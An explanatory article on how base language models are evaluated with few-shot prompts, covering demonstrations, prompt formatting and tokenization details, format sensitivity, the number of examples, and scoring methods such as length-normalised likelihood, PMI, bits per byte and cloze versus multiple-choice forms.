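# Few-shot evaluation of base language models: prompts, example sampling and averaging over trials

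## Base models and why they are tested with worked examples

A language model is a program that takes a run of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage of building one, developers run the model over huge amounts of web pages, books, papers and code, and adjust its weights (the millions or billions of numbers inside the network) so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. A model with only this training is a base model. The assistants most people use are instruction-tuned models, which are base models that a developer has trained further to answer requests.

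Pretraining lowers the average of −log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) over the training text, where tᵢ is the token at position i. To produce new text, software picks a token from the model's distribution, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. Nothing in this procedure marks text as a question that somebody wants answered. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model, could produce untruthful or toxic text partly because it was trained to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do what a user wants.

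The question "What is the capital of Kenya?" is followed by an answer on some web pages and by another question on quiz sheets and homework lists, so both are good predictions of the next line. In an invented example, a model gives a probability of 0.7 to another question and 0.3 to an answer, and within the answers it gives "Nairobi" 0.9. The probability of "Nairobi" is then 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. An evaluator who always takes the most probable next token will probably get the start of another question and mark the model wrong, even though the model gives Nairobi a much higher probability than any other city.

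*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's instruction-tuned InstructGPT, includes for comparison some outputs in which GPT-3 continued the prompt instead of answering it. Given a nonsense question about why one should eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 asked what one can learn from socks, then continued with a list of questions and answers. Asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three more requests for stories. Asked about a piece of code, it listed four lettered options without choosing one, though it answered that question about half the time. The researchers hand-picked the prompts, and they warn that the sock example understates GPT-3's ability to answer questions, because nobody had prompted it into a "question answering" mode. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios'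 *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

Newer base models also continue prompts instead of answering them. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, describe what they call completion traps in base versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. One prompt asked for a creative solution to an overworked student's problems. Llama continued with another question, and Gemma with marking rules that offered partial credit. When a coding prompt ended with the symbol that closes a block of code, the base models often returned nothing, presumably because that symbol often comes at the end of a document in their pretraining text. Cheng and colleagues had to delete the symbol by hand.

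Base models vary in how much help they need, though. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) measured how often several base models answered questions with and without a template, meaning fixed wording and labels around the question. The Qwen2.5 models answered 100% of the time without a template. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest rate without one, so the paper calls it a "nearly pure base model". *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also describes Qwen2.5 as strong at following instructions before instruction tuning. One likely reason for the differences is that developers now include instruction-like text in the later stages of pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The term "base model" therefore refers to a stage of development, and models at that stage respond quite differently to a question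 on its own.

### Benchmarks, demonstrations and shots

The usual remedy is to write a prompt (the text the model has to continue) that looks like a document in which the answer comes next. Before the question about Kenya, the evaluator puts two solved questions in the same layout, one about Peru with the answer Lima and one about Norway with the answer Oslo. When the Kenya question is then followed by the label "Answer:", the model is very likely to continue with the name of a city. In the invented example, the solved questions raise the 0.3 towards 1 and leave the 0.9 roughly unchanged. Real prompts won't separate the two so cleanly.

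Each solved example in the prompt is called a demonstration, or shot. The unanswered question at the end is the item, and only the model's answers to items are scored. A prompt with k demonstrations and one item is a k-shot prompt. The items come from a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of questions with known answers and a scoring rule. Benchmark makers commonly divide their questions into a training set, a smaller development set for choosing settings, and a test set for the final score. Evaluators draw the demonstrations from a pool of solved questions, usually the training or development set. The training set gets its name from the practice of training a separate model for each benchmark, but a few-shot test involves no training.

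Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, established the terms evaluators still use. In their zero-shot setting, the model gets an instruction in ordinary language and no demonstrations. The one-shot setting adds a single demonstration, and the few-shot setting allows as many as fit. For GPT-3, which had room for 2,048 tokens, that typically meant 10 to 100, though three or five is common now. They treated one-shot as a separate setting because it resembles how people often receive a task. Someone hiring crowd workers, for example, will commonly show them one finished example. They thought zero-shot was in some cases "unfairly hard" even for a person, since somebody told to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash could reasonably ask what columns it should have.

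The model's weights do not change in any of these settings, whereas in fine-tuning a developer updates them on thousands of examples or more. Demonstrations are only text in the input, so nothing carries over from one prompt to the next. Brown and his co-authors call the effect "in-context learning", but they deliberately leave open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from its pretraining text.

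### What demonstrations did for GPT-3

GPT-3 is long obsolete, but its results still clearly show how much the demonstrations can matter, and how unevenly. The table gives the percentage of items that Brown and colleagues scored as correct for the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters (weights).

| Benchmark | Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | answer trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
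| WebQuestions | answer short factual questions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions | answer factual questions, often on fine detail | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| LAMBADA | supply the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| HellaSwag | choose the best ending for a text | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |

On TriviaQA, the model already did well from an instruction alone, and demonstrations added about seven points. Part of that gain may come from a change of questions, because the few-shot score (71.2) comes from the benchmark's official test server, while the zero-shot and one-shot (68.0) scores come from the development set.

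WebQuestions is the more informative case because the score nearly tripled. The model had no documents to consult in any setting, and solved questions on other subjects would seldom contain the answer to the one being tested. So most of the 27-point gain must come from answers that the same weights could already produce with a better prompt. Brown's team suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's pretraining text and that the demonstrations let it adapt. Anyone who ran only the zero-shot test would have badly underestimated the model's ability on this benchmark.

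LAMBADA is unusual in that one demonstration gave a lower score than none. Each item is a passage with its last word missing, and nothing in ordinary prose shows that exactly one word should complete the sentence. The model therefore also gives probability to longer continuations that would fit. For the one-shot and few-shot tests, the researchers rewrote each passage with a blank at the end, followed by an arrow and the missing word. Several such examples make it clear that a single word comes next, but one example gives the model an unfamiliar layout and very little evidence of what it means. The researchers similarly say that the one-shot score was perhaps lower because models of every size needed several examples to recognise the pattern.

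However, the zero-shot test used a different format, so the fall from 76.2 to 72.5 reflects both the new format and the added demonstration, and the published numbers don't show how much each contributed. Only the rise from 72.5 to 86.4 compares scores from the same format. The effect also depended on model size. Moving from zero-shot to few-shot improved GPT-3's accuracy by 10% but cut that of the smallest model in the series by almost 20%. A few-shot score therefore depends partly on how well a model can use demonstrations, and a weak model may do worse with them than without.

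HellaSwag hardly moved. Choosing the likeliest ending for a text is close to what pretraining already optimises, which left the demonstrations little to clarify.

### Who tests base models now

These tests are run mostly by developers, because pretraining accounts for most of the cost of building a model. Ettinger and colleagues put the base model at over 90% of their computing budget. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took roughly 56 days, of which about 47 went into its base model. By the time developers have an instruction-tuned model to test, they have already made the expensive decisions. Some also argue that the later stages add fairly little ability of their own. OpenAI described its instruction tuning as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had, reasoning that it used less than 2% of the computing and data of pretraining. If that is even roughly right, developers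 have another reason to find out early what the base model can do.

Choosing the pretraining data is one such decision. The Olmo 3 team trained many models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture of sources, used their test scores to fit a formula that predicts scores from the mixture, and picked the mixture with the best prediction. Models that small often do no better than chance on a benchmark, so the team measured the probability they gave to the correct answer instead of counting right answers. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared ways of testing 26 models of two billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining text, which was in Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. One criterion was whether scores rose steadily during training, and on that measure five demonstrations beat none in 84% of the comparisons.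 But even when both used five demonstrations, two ways of scoring ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders, so a developer's choice of corpus could depend on the scoring method.

Developers also follow a single model through training by testing its checkpoints, the copies of the weights that they save along the way. Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026) reruns the same benchmarks on each new checkpoint and compares two checkpoints question by question, which helps to show whether a small change in the average is an improvement or noise. Such small changes can affect which checkpoint developers release. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a project to build an open search system, released the checkpoint with the highest value of CORE, a composite benchmark score, instead of the final one, which scored 0.004 lower. Its report notes that the score was fluctuating slightly at that point in training.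 The choice was probably harmless, but picking the highest of several fluctuating scores tends to make the released model look better than it is.

Comparing open models is the most public use of these tests. Ettinger's team compared the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model with eleven others. In mathematics it scored 61.9, against 49.3 for Marin, another fully open model of the same size. On multiple-choice science it scored 74.5 and Marin 75.9. The gaps are often much narrower. *No Second Run* (2026) ranks its new base model second of seven, with an average of 73.13 over 13 benchmarks, while the third-place model averages 73.07.

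Some benchmarks are too hard to separate base models. *Think Twice* (2026), the report on the Metis-1.6 models, gave every model identical prompts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, scores with five demonstrations differed widely, with 54.80 for the report's own Logos model and 76.70 for Qwen3 8B. On the 2026 AIME, a hard mathematics contest, no base model in the same table scored above 3.33%, or one problem in thirty. A small enough model also scores close to chance on MMLU, which is 25% because each question has four options. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reran its comparison model, the billion-parameter OLMo 2, and reproduced the published MMLU score of 26.9 exactly.

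Finally, the tests show what further pretraining added or removed. A developer who continues training a base model on text from one field wants to know what the model gained in that field and what it lost elsewhere. In the Olmo 3 report, Ettinger and colleagues give separate scores after the main pretraining, after a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and after a stage that extends the model to longer documents. They kept question-and-answer data out of the main stage partly because it tends to have an outsized effect on evaluation results, which would make other data sources harder to compare. A score that rises after midtraining may therefore reflect new knowledge, or more practice with text laid out like the test.

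## The text of the prompt and the number of examples

### One prompt, piece by piece

The prompt below has five demonstrations and one item. The questions are invented, and the layout follows *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard that specifies in detail how to test a base model on multiple-choice benchmarks.

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about geography.

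Question: What is the capital of Peru?
 A. Quito
 B. Lima
 C. Bogotá
 D. La Paz
Answer: B

Question: What is the capital of Norway?
 A. Stockholm
 B. Copenhagen
 C. Helsinki
 D. Oslo
Answer: D

Question: Which river flows through Cairo?
 A. Nile
 B. Niger
 C. Congo
 D. Zambezi
Answer: A

Question: Which ocean lies between Africa and Australia?
 A. Atlantic
 B. Arctic
 C. Indian
 D. Pacific
Answer: C

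Question: Which country has the largest area?
 A. Canada
 B. Russia
 C. China
 D. Brazil
Answer: B

Question: What is the capital of Kenya?
 A. Kampala
 B. Mombasa
 C. Nairobi
 D. Dodoma
Answer:
```

The prompt opens with MMLU's standard line, with the subject filled in. For a model that only continues text, this line makes exam questions about geography more probable before the first one appears. It probably matters little once five demonstrations follow. Gu and colleagues keep the line because it came with MMLU, but they add no instructions to other benchmarks, partly because earlier work had found that naming the subject hardly changed how models ranked.

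"Question:" marks the start of each block, and repeating it makes the text look like a list of similar blocks. The OLMES prompts use other words where the item isn't a question, such as "Goal:" for PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks. Older prompts were less consistent. The GPT-3 paper, for example, used both "Question:" and "Q:".

The lettered options reduce the answer to a single letter. Without them the model could reasonably continue with "Nairobi", "It is Nairobi" or "Nairobi, which lies in the south of the country", and the evaluator would have to decide which of these to accept. The options also need to come after the question. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of multiple-choice prompts, put the options before the question, and the accuracy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on MMLU fell from 63.9% to 48.0%. This is probably because these models process text from left to right,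 so they can't use a later question when processing the options.

"Answer:" marks where the answer goes. A single letter follows it in all five demonstrations, so the model gives a letter a much higher probability after the last "Answer:" than a city name or an explanation. The prompt ends with that last "Answer:", and the evaluator compares the probabilities that the model gives to the four letters.

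The blank line ends a block. The *Task Configuration Reference* of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program for running benchmarks, gives two newline characters as the default separator between demonstrations, as OLMES does. Brown and colleagues used one or two newlines for GPT-3, depending on the task.

The test item has to follow exactly the same template as the demonstrations. If it ended with "The correct option is" instead of "Answer:", the prompt would contain no example of what comes after those words, and the five demonstrations would help much less.

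### The space before the letter

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually joins a space to the word or letter after it. A "D" at the start of a line and a "D" after a space are therefore different tokens in many vocabularies. In Llama 3.1, the first is token 35 and the second is token 423. Any connection the network makes between them has to come from pretraining.

In the most common layout, each option begins at the start of a line, so the list contains the "D" token without a space. The answer comes after "Answer:" and a space, so it is the "D" token that includes the space. Gu and colleagues put a space in front of every option letter, as in the prompt above, so that the letter in the list and the letter in the answer are the same token. They show this with the tokenizers of Llama 2 and OLMo, Ai2's earlier open model.

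A related mistake is to end the prompt with a space after "Answer:". The tokenizer then makes that space a separate token, and the evaluator must look up the probability of the letter without a space. In ordinary text the tokenizer would have joined the space and the letter, so the training data presumably contains very few bare letters after a separate space.

Some evaluations tokenize the space before the answer letter separately, and others tokenize it together with the letter. *Mind the Gap* compared the two versions on 15 models, including many base models. All 15 scored higher on MMLU when the space was part of the letter's token, and the difference was statistically significant for 13 of them. Llama 3.1 8B gained 2.5 points without demonstrations and 1.9 points with five, so demonstrations written in the same way do not remove the difference. The largest gain was over 11 points, for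 Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag. The choice also changed which model came first on MMLU. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3 to 81.9 with the separate space, but trailed it by 82.6 to 83.2 with the joined one.

There is less evidence for the extra spaces in the option list. With the answer's space joined to the letter, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.3 with spaces in the list and 63.9 without them. This result is limited to one model tested without demonstrations, but it suggests that the model already connects the two tokens well enough. The extra spaces are probably harmless, but leaving a space at the end of the prompt is an error.

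### Stopping a generated answer

The model can answer the prompt above with one token. For an open question or a mathematics problem, it has to write out the answer, and the evaluator has to decide where that answer ends.

If the same prompt has no lettered options, a base model may well continue the last "Answer:" with "Nairobi". It will then probably produce a blank line, another question such as "Question: What is the capital of Ghana?", an answer to that, and so on until it reaches a limit, because a document with six solved questions in a row very likely has a seventh. Instruction tuning trains a model to finish its reply with a special end token, but a base model has learned to produce such a token only where a document ends, and nothing in the prompt suggests that this one ends after the question about Kenya.

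The evaluation software therefore cuts the text off. In lm-evaluation-harness, the evaluator can set a list of strings at which generation stops and a maximum number of new tokens. A blank line works well as a stop string when every answer fits on one line. On a mathematics test where the model writes its solution in several paragraphs, a blank line would cut the solution off after the first paragraph, so "Question:" is a better choice.

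Stopping generation too late or too early lowers the score for reasons unrelated to ability. Many scoring programs for mathematics take the last number in the output as the answer. If the model solves the problem correctly and then goes on to invent and answer another one, the program grades the answer to the invented problem. If generation stops at the first newline and the model starts its answer on a new line, the program receives an empty string.

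### How far small changes of format move the score

Much of the concern about formatting goes back to *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar that varies a prompt's separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering style to generate formats that a person would all read the same way. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten formats at random and kept the same demonstrations in the same order. They then calculated the spread, which is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst.

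The median spread across prompt formats was 7.5 percentage points, over several models (mostly base models from the Llama 2 and Falcon families) and with either one or five demonstrations. The largest spread was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. The effect persisted with larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, which is a serious problem for comparing models. When either Llama 2 13B or 70B led the other by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that it trailed by at least two points under another.

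In one example, the task was to sort passages into four kinds of stereotype. Accuracy was 4.3% with a colon after "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without the colons. Guessing at random among four labels would give about 25%, so the format with colons must have pushed the model strongly towards wrong labels rather than just making its answers more random.

However, a spread is the gap between the best and worst formats, so it can only grow as an evaluator tries more of them. It shows how much an unlucky choice could lower accuracy, but the typical effect is smaller. When Sclar's team changed one detail at a time and scored the answers by probability, accuracy moved by five points or more in 11% of cases.

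Gu and colleagues found still smaller effects when they stayed close to a natural layout. They replaced the full stop after each option letter with a bracket, added a newline before the answer label, and changed "Answer" to "Correct answer". Across five base models and three benchmarks, no score changed by more than 1.8 points, which is within about one or two standard errors. They tested only one alternative format, so scores could still vary more across many formats. But the result suggests that much of the variation in scores comes from odd formats that few evaluators would choose.

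Newer models are also sensitive, at least under some conditions. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character between demonstrations, trying a newline and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. All their models were instruction-tuned. On MMLU, scores with the best and worst characters differed by 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 29 for Gemma 2 9B and 16 for Llama 3.1 70B. By choosing the character, they could put any of the models they compared in first place. GPT-4o had the widest gap, at 46 points, but most of it came from two characters. It scored 33% with a question mark and 49% with a colon, and between 61% and 79% with the other 28.

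A newline, the usual separator between examples, was among the best for most of the open models. Adding a line that named the separator also helped, and raised Qwen2.5 7B's average on MMLU by 14 points. Adding more examples did not reliably help. On Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' questions by topic, Llama 3.1 8B could score anywhere from 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a newline separated the examples, and the gap persisted as the number of examples rose from two to ten.

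These gaps are probably larger than a careful test of a base model would show. Su and colleagues put the whole prompt inside each model's chat format, and their published settings also delete the space between "Answer:" and the letter. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached only 52% on MMLU with its best separator, while the same model scored 68.7% in *Mind the Gap* with no demonstrations. When an unusual layout has already lowered a model's score, further changes to the layout may well affect the score more.

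Some of the apparent sensitivity also comes from the software that extracts answers from the models' output. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks with five kinds of instructions about output format, and collected 140,000 responses. Sensitivity differed sharply between the models, and much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether the software could extract an answer. Comparing the probabilities of four answer letters avoids this problem because it always produces an answer. But Sclar's team also found large effects with probability scoring, so extraction failures cannot explain all of the sensitivity.

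Researchers still treat prompt sensitivity as an unsolved problem. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and includes a study of 20 models on 39 tasks in which rewording the instruction changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Comparing base models requires, at a minimum, choosing an ordinary prompt format before seeing any scores, using it for every model, and publishing it exactly, including the spaces and newlines.

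### How many demonstrations to use

Brown and colleagues treated k, the number of demonstrations, as a setting to tune. They found that more demonstrations were "usually but not always better". Where a benchmark had separate development and test sets, they tried a few values of k on the development set and used the best one on the test set. For StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, they used 70. This procedure is fair because it doesn't use the test items to choose k. But it makes scores hard to compare, since two models may end up with different prompts.

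Benchmarks later settled on fixed but different numbers of demonstrations. MMLU came with five for each subject, and most evaluators kept them. The Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking, used 25 for ARC-Challenge (school science questions), 10 for HellaSwag and 5 for WinoGrande, in which the model fills a gap in a sentence. HELM, Stanford's evaluation project, used none for HellaSwag. These numbers are largely conventions and don't follow from what the tasks require.

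Gu and colleagues fixed k at five for every benchmark in OLMES to limit computation and because they judged that more examples generally make no meaningful difference. Published scores that they collected allow a rough check. Meta and Gu's team both tested three base models on ARC-Challenge with lettered options, Meta using 25 demonstrations and Gu's team using five. Llama 2 7B scored 53.7 with 25 and 52.6 with five, Llama 2 13B scored 67.6 and 67.3, and Llama 3 8B scored 78.6 and 79.3. The demonstrations themselves also differed, so this isn't a clean experiment, but the scores show no large benefit from the twenty extra examples.

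The GPT-3 results and the 2026 comparison by Qian, Samuel and colleagues indicate that going from no examples to a few makes more difference than adding further examples. Once the model assigns nearly all its probability to the four answer letters, another example in the same layout has little further effect.

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, July 2026), which might seem to contradict this, tested five instruction-tuned models, so it provides little direct evidence about base models. Each model sorted 200 news articles into four categories, with between zero and eight demonstrations. The table gives the models' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1, penalise both missed and wrongly assigned labels, and weight the four categories equally.

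| Model | k = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

No value of k was best for every model. The gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini were too small to distinguish from chance with 200 articles. Llama 3.1 8B improved greatly with one example, as a base model might. Dwivedi and Soni think that it could already classify the articles but needed to see the output format. The two other Llama models did best with no examples, which is plausible for models trained to follow instructions such as "respond with only the category name".

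The design cannot show that the number of examples caused these changes, though, because Dwivedi and Soni used one fixed set of demonstrations for each k, sorted by category. The results in each column therefore depend on which examples were used and their order, as well as on their number. With one, two or three examples, at least one category never appears. A different set of examples might have changed the uneven results for Llama 4 Scout considerably.

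There is also some doubt about how they read the answers of Llama 3.3 70B. Their first program failed to find a category in 76% of its outputs at k = 5, which gave an F1 of 0.26, and a corrected program raised this to 0.79. They attribute the failures to long replies that name the category at the end. But the first program, as printed in the paper, searches the whole reply and would have found the category in their own example. Their limit of 20 tokens would also have cut that example off before the category appeared. Something else probably caused the failures, and the results for this model are less secure than the reported p-values suggest.

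The cost of more demonstrations is much easier to work out than the benefit. Dwivedi and Soni give the length of a prompt as approximately

L(k) ≈ L(opening line) + L(item) + k × (average length of a demonstration).

If each question with its options takes 80 tokens, every additional demonstration adds about 1.1 million tokens to a run over MMLU's 14,042 test items. Five demonstrations add 5.6 million and 25 add 28 million. If all the items share the same demonstrations, the software can process that part once and reuse the result, which saves most of the added computation. It can't do this if it draws new demonstrations for every item, as Brown and colleagues did.

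Prompt length was once a hard limit as well. In GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, 25 such demonstrations would take up 2,000 and leave no room for the item. OLMES keeps the same limit so that older and newer models receive identical prompts, and with five demonstrations only a few MMLU items reach it. Newer models accept far longer prompts, so for them the number of demonstrations depends mostly on how else the compute could be used. If no computation is reused, one 25-shot run takes about as much compute as four 5-shot runs. Four runs with different demonstrations would probably be the better use of it, because they would also show how much the score depends on the choice of examples.

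## How the model's answer is read and scored

Evaluators have three ways to get an answer from a base model. They can compare the probabilities of the option letters, compare the probabilities of the full answer texts, or they can let the model generate text and then search that text for an answer.

The prompt about Kenya is multiple-choice, so the software compares only the probabilities the model gives to the four letters. If C has a probability of 0.02 and the other letters have less, the software records C, even though the model would almost certainly have written something else.

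In the cloze form, the prompt contains the question and "Answer:" but no options. The software appends "Kampala", "Mombasa", "Nairobi" and "Dodoma" in turn and calculates the probability the model assigns to each. Their order can't affect the result, because the model processes each option separately. For the same reason, an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense, as Gu and colleagues point out. The cloze form also works without demonstrations, since the model doesn't have to learn that a letter comes next. *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) used it for that reason. A less common hybrid form lists the options without letters and scores their full texts.

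When the model writes its own answer, the software usually generates it by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and then compares it with a reference answer. Exact match gives a point only if the two are identical after minor clean-up, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "Nairobi" and the model writes "Nairobi in Kenya", one of the answer's three words is in the reference (precision 1/3) and the answer contains every word of the reference (recall 1), so F1 is 2 × (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5.

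When a model's developer doesn't give access to its probabilities, the model has to be scored on the text it generates. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, used generated text for closed models for this reason, but ranked answers by probability for open ones. A gap in scores between the two groups could come partly from the difference in scoring.

Scores for written answers can also be far too low. Ettinger and colleagues note that the lists of accepted answers are often incomplete, so they made multiple-choice versions of five benchmarks, answered by letter, with wrong options written by another language model. On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, the Gemma 3 27B base model scored 95.8 with letters and 12.4 when it had to write its answers. Olmo 3 32B scored 96.4 with letters and 74.1 in writing. Writing an answer is harder than picking one,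 but Gemma probably understood the passages about as well as Olmo did and lost most of its points because of the form or length of its answers.

### From token probabilities to a score

The probability of an answer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Software adds logarithms instead, because the product soon becomes too small to store accurately. For a prompt x and an answer a with tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, the log-likelihood is

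ℓ(a) = Σⱼ log p(aⱼ | x, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁).

Each term is negative or zero, so a longer answer tends to have a lower total even when it is right. Evaluators use three corrections:

- By token: ℓ(a) / (number of tokens in a)
- By character: ℓ(a) / (number of characters in a)
- By unconditional probability: ℓ(a) − log P(a | u), where u is a prompt without the question, such as "Answer:" alone

The last correction is called pointwise mutual information (PMI). It measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer, so an answer doesn't score higher just because its wording is common.

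In an invented example, the question is "Where does the Nile end?" and the options are Cairo, the Mediterranean Sea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The model gives " the" a probability of 0.3, then " Mediterranean" 0.25, then " Sea" 0.8. Multiplying these gives the whole answer a probability of 0.06, which has a natural logarithm of −2.81. The unconditional probabilities are 0.0005 for Cairo, 0.00002 for the Mediterranean Sea and 0.00001 for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The character counts include the space before the answer, as in OLMES.

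| Answer | Tokens | Characters | Probability | ℓ | By token | By character | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo | 1 | 6 | 0.100 | **−2.30** | −2.30 | −0.384 | 5.30 |
| the Mediterranean Sea | 3 | 22 | 0.060 | −2.81 | −0.94 | **−0.128** | **8.01** |
| the Democratic Republic of the Congo | 6 | 37 | 0.005 | −5.30 | **−0.88** | −0.143 | 6.21 |

Without a correction, Cairo scores highest because it is a single token. Dividing by the number of tokens puts the Congo first, although the model gives it one-twelfth the probability of the right answer, the Mediterranean. The words after "the Democratic" are almost certain, and these easy tokens raise the average. Dividing by the number of characters puts the Mediterranean narrowly ahead, and PMI puts it clearly ahead. The same probabilities therefore give the right answer under two rules and a wrong one under the other two.

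Gu and colleagues compared the rules on 15 base models. For all 15, dividing by characters gave the highest score on HellaSwag, and PMI gave the highest score on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. They prescribe PMI for benchmarks whose answers have unusual wording, such as "Whirlpool bath" instead of "Bathtub", and dividing by characters for most others. They use no correction on BoolQ, where the answer is yes or no. Dividing by characters helped some models there, but only because "yes" is one letter longer than "no".

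Using one fixed rule per benchmark lowered scores only slightly compared with picking the best rule for each model. The average drop was 1.1 points on BoolQ and at most 0.6 on the other benchmarks. So an evaluator can choose the correction rule in advance, as long as every model gets the same one.

### Accuracy, answer probability and bits per byte

Accuracy is the share of items on which the correct answer has the highest score. It ignores how close the scores are. If an earlier copy of the model had given the Mediterranean 0.01 and Cairo 0.10, the correct answer's score would have risen sixfold to 0.06, but uncorrected accuracy on the item would still be zero because Cairo stayed at 0.10.

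Answer probability is the probability of the correct answer, here 0.06. A related measure divides this by the total probability of all the options, which gives 0.06 / 0.165 = 0.36. Evaluators can also calculate answer probability from a corrected score. With the character correction it is e^(−0.128) = 0.88, which is the geometric mean probability per character rather than the probability of the whole answer.

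Bits per byte expresses nearly the same thing on another scale:

BPB(a) = −log₂ P(a | x) / (number of bytes in a).

A byte stores one unaccented letter. The Mediterranean answer scores 4.06 bits over 22 bytes, or 0.18 bits per byte (BPB), and lower is better. For plain English text, 2^−BPB is exactly the character-corrected answer probability (here, 2^−0.18 ≈ 0.88). Because the measure counts bytes, it doesn't depend directly on how a model's tokenizer splits the answer.

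Bits per byte is useful mainly for small models. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) tested models of up to a billion parameters on twenty benchmarks, and on eight of them every model scored at chance or below 3%. Because small models can score this low, Ettinger and colleagues compared data mixtures for Olmo 3 with a "Base Easy" suite, which measures bits per byte on the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, a human-written solution to a mathematics problem, or a reference program. It showed differences even between models of 190 million parameters. They also checked that small models' rankings on the easy suite agreed with rankings on the main suite, which mostly counts right answers.

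In one test, a better mixture of data lowered bits per byte on mathematics from 0.719 to 0.617. Over a solution of 100 bytes, that saves about ten bits, which makes the solution roughly a thousand times more probable, though the model may still be unable to write it. Evaluators can also use reference texts to cover tasks on which small models would otherwise score zero. *The COUNT* (2026) averages bits per byte over 74 test configurations, but accuracy over only the 41 that are multiple-choice.

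The weakness of bits per byte is that it doesn't account for wrong answers. A model that has seen more text in the style of exam solutions will assign higher probability to correct and incorrect solutions alike. Ettinger's team tried to limit this effect when they measured how well models predict chat text. They briefly fine-tuned a small model on chats and then ignored the tokens that became much more probable, reasoning that those tokens mostly reflected style.

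### Cloze form or multiple-choice form

The choice between cloze and multiple-choice form usually affects accuracy much more than the length correction does. Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores that show how large the effect can be.

| Model | Open LLM Leaderboard: cloze, 25 demonstrations | Llama 2 paper: cloze, no demonstrations | Llama 3 model card: multiple-choice, 25 demonstrations | OLMES: better of the two forms, 5 demonstrations |
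|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 47.9 | 42.4 | – | 49.7 (cloze) |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1 | 45.9 | 53.7 | 54.2 (cloze) |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4 | 49.4 | 67.6 | 67.3 (multiple-choice) |
| Mistral 7B | 60.0 | – | – | 78.6 (multiple-choice) |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2 | – | 78.6 | 79.3 (multiple-choice) |

Llama 3 8B scored 0.8 points higher than Llama 2 13B on the leaderboard, so a reader would reasonably have called them equal. In Meta's model card, it scored 11 points higher. Both sources labelled the test "25-shot ARC-Challenge", and both results were correct for what they measured.

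The cloze form limits strong models because they can't compare the options. A model may give most of its probability to a correct answer worded differently from any of the options. Llama 3 70B scored 69.0 in cloze form and 93.7 in multiple-choice form, a reduction in errors of about four fifths.

Weak models can score near chance when they answer with a letter but clearly above chance in cloze form, as the eight weakest of Gu's 15 models did on ARC-Challenge. To answer with a letter, a model has to match its preferred answer to a label in the list and then produce that label, a skill it acquires during pretraining. A seven-billion-parameter OLMo model stayed at chance on lettered MMLU questions until it had processed about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was already rising. Its lettered score later overtook its cloze score, which levelled off.

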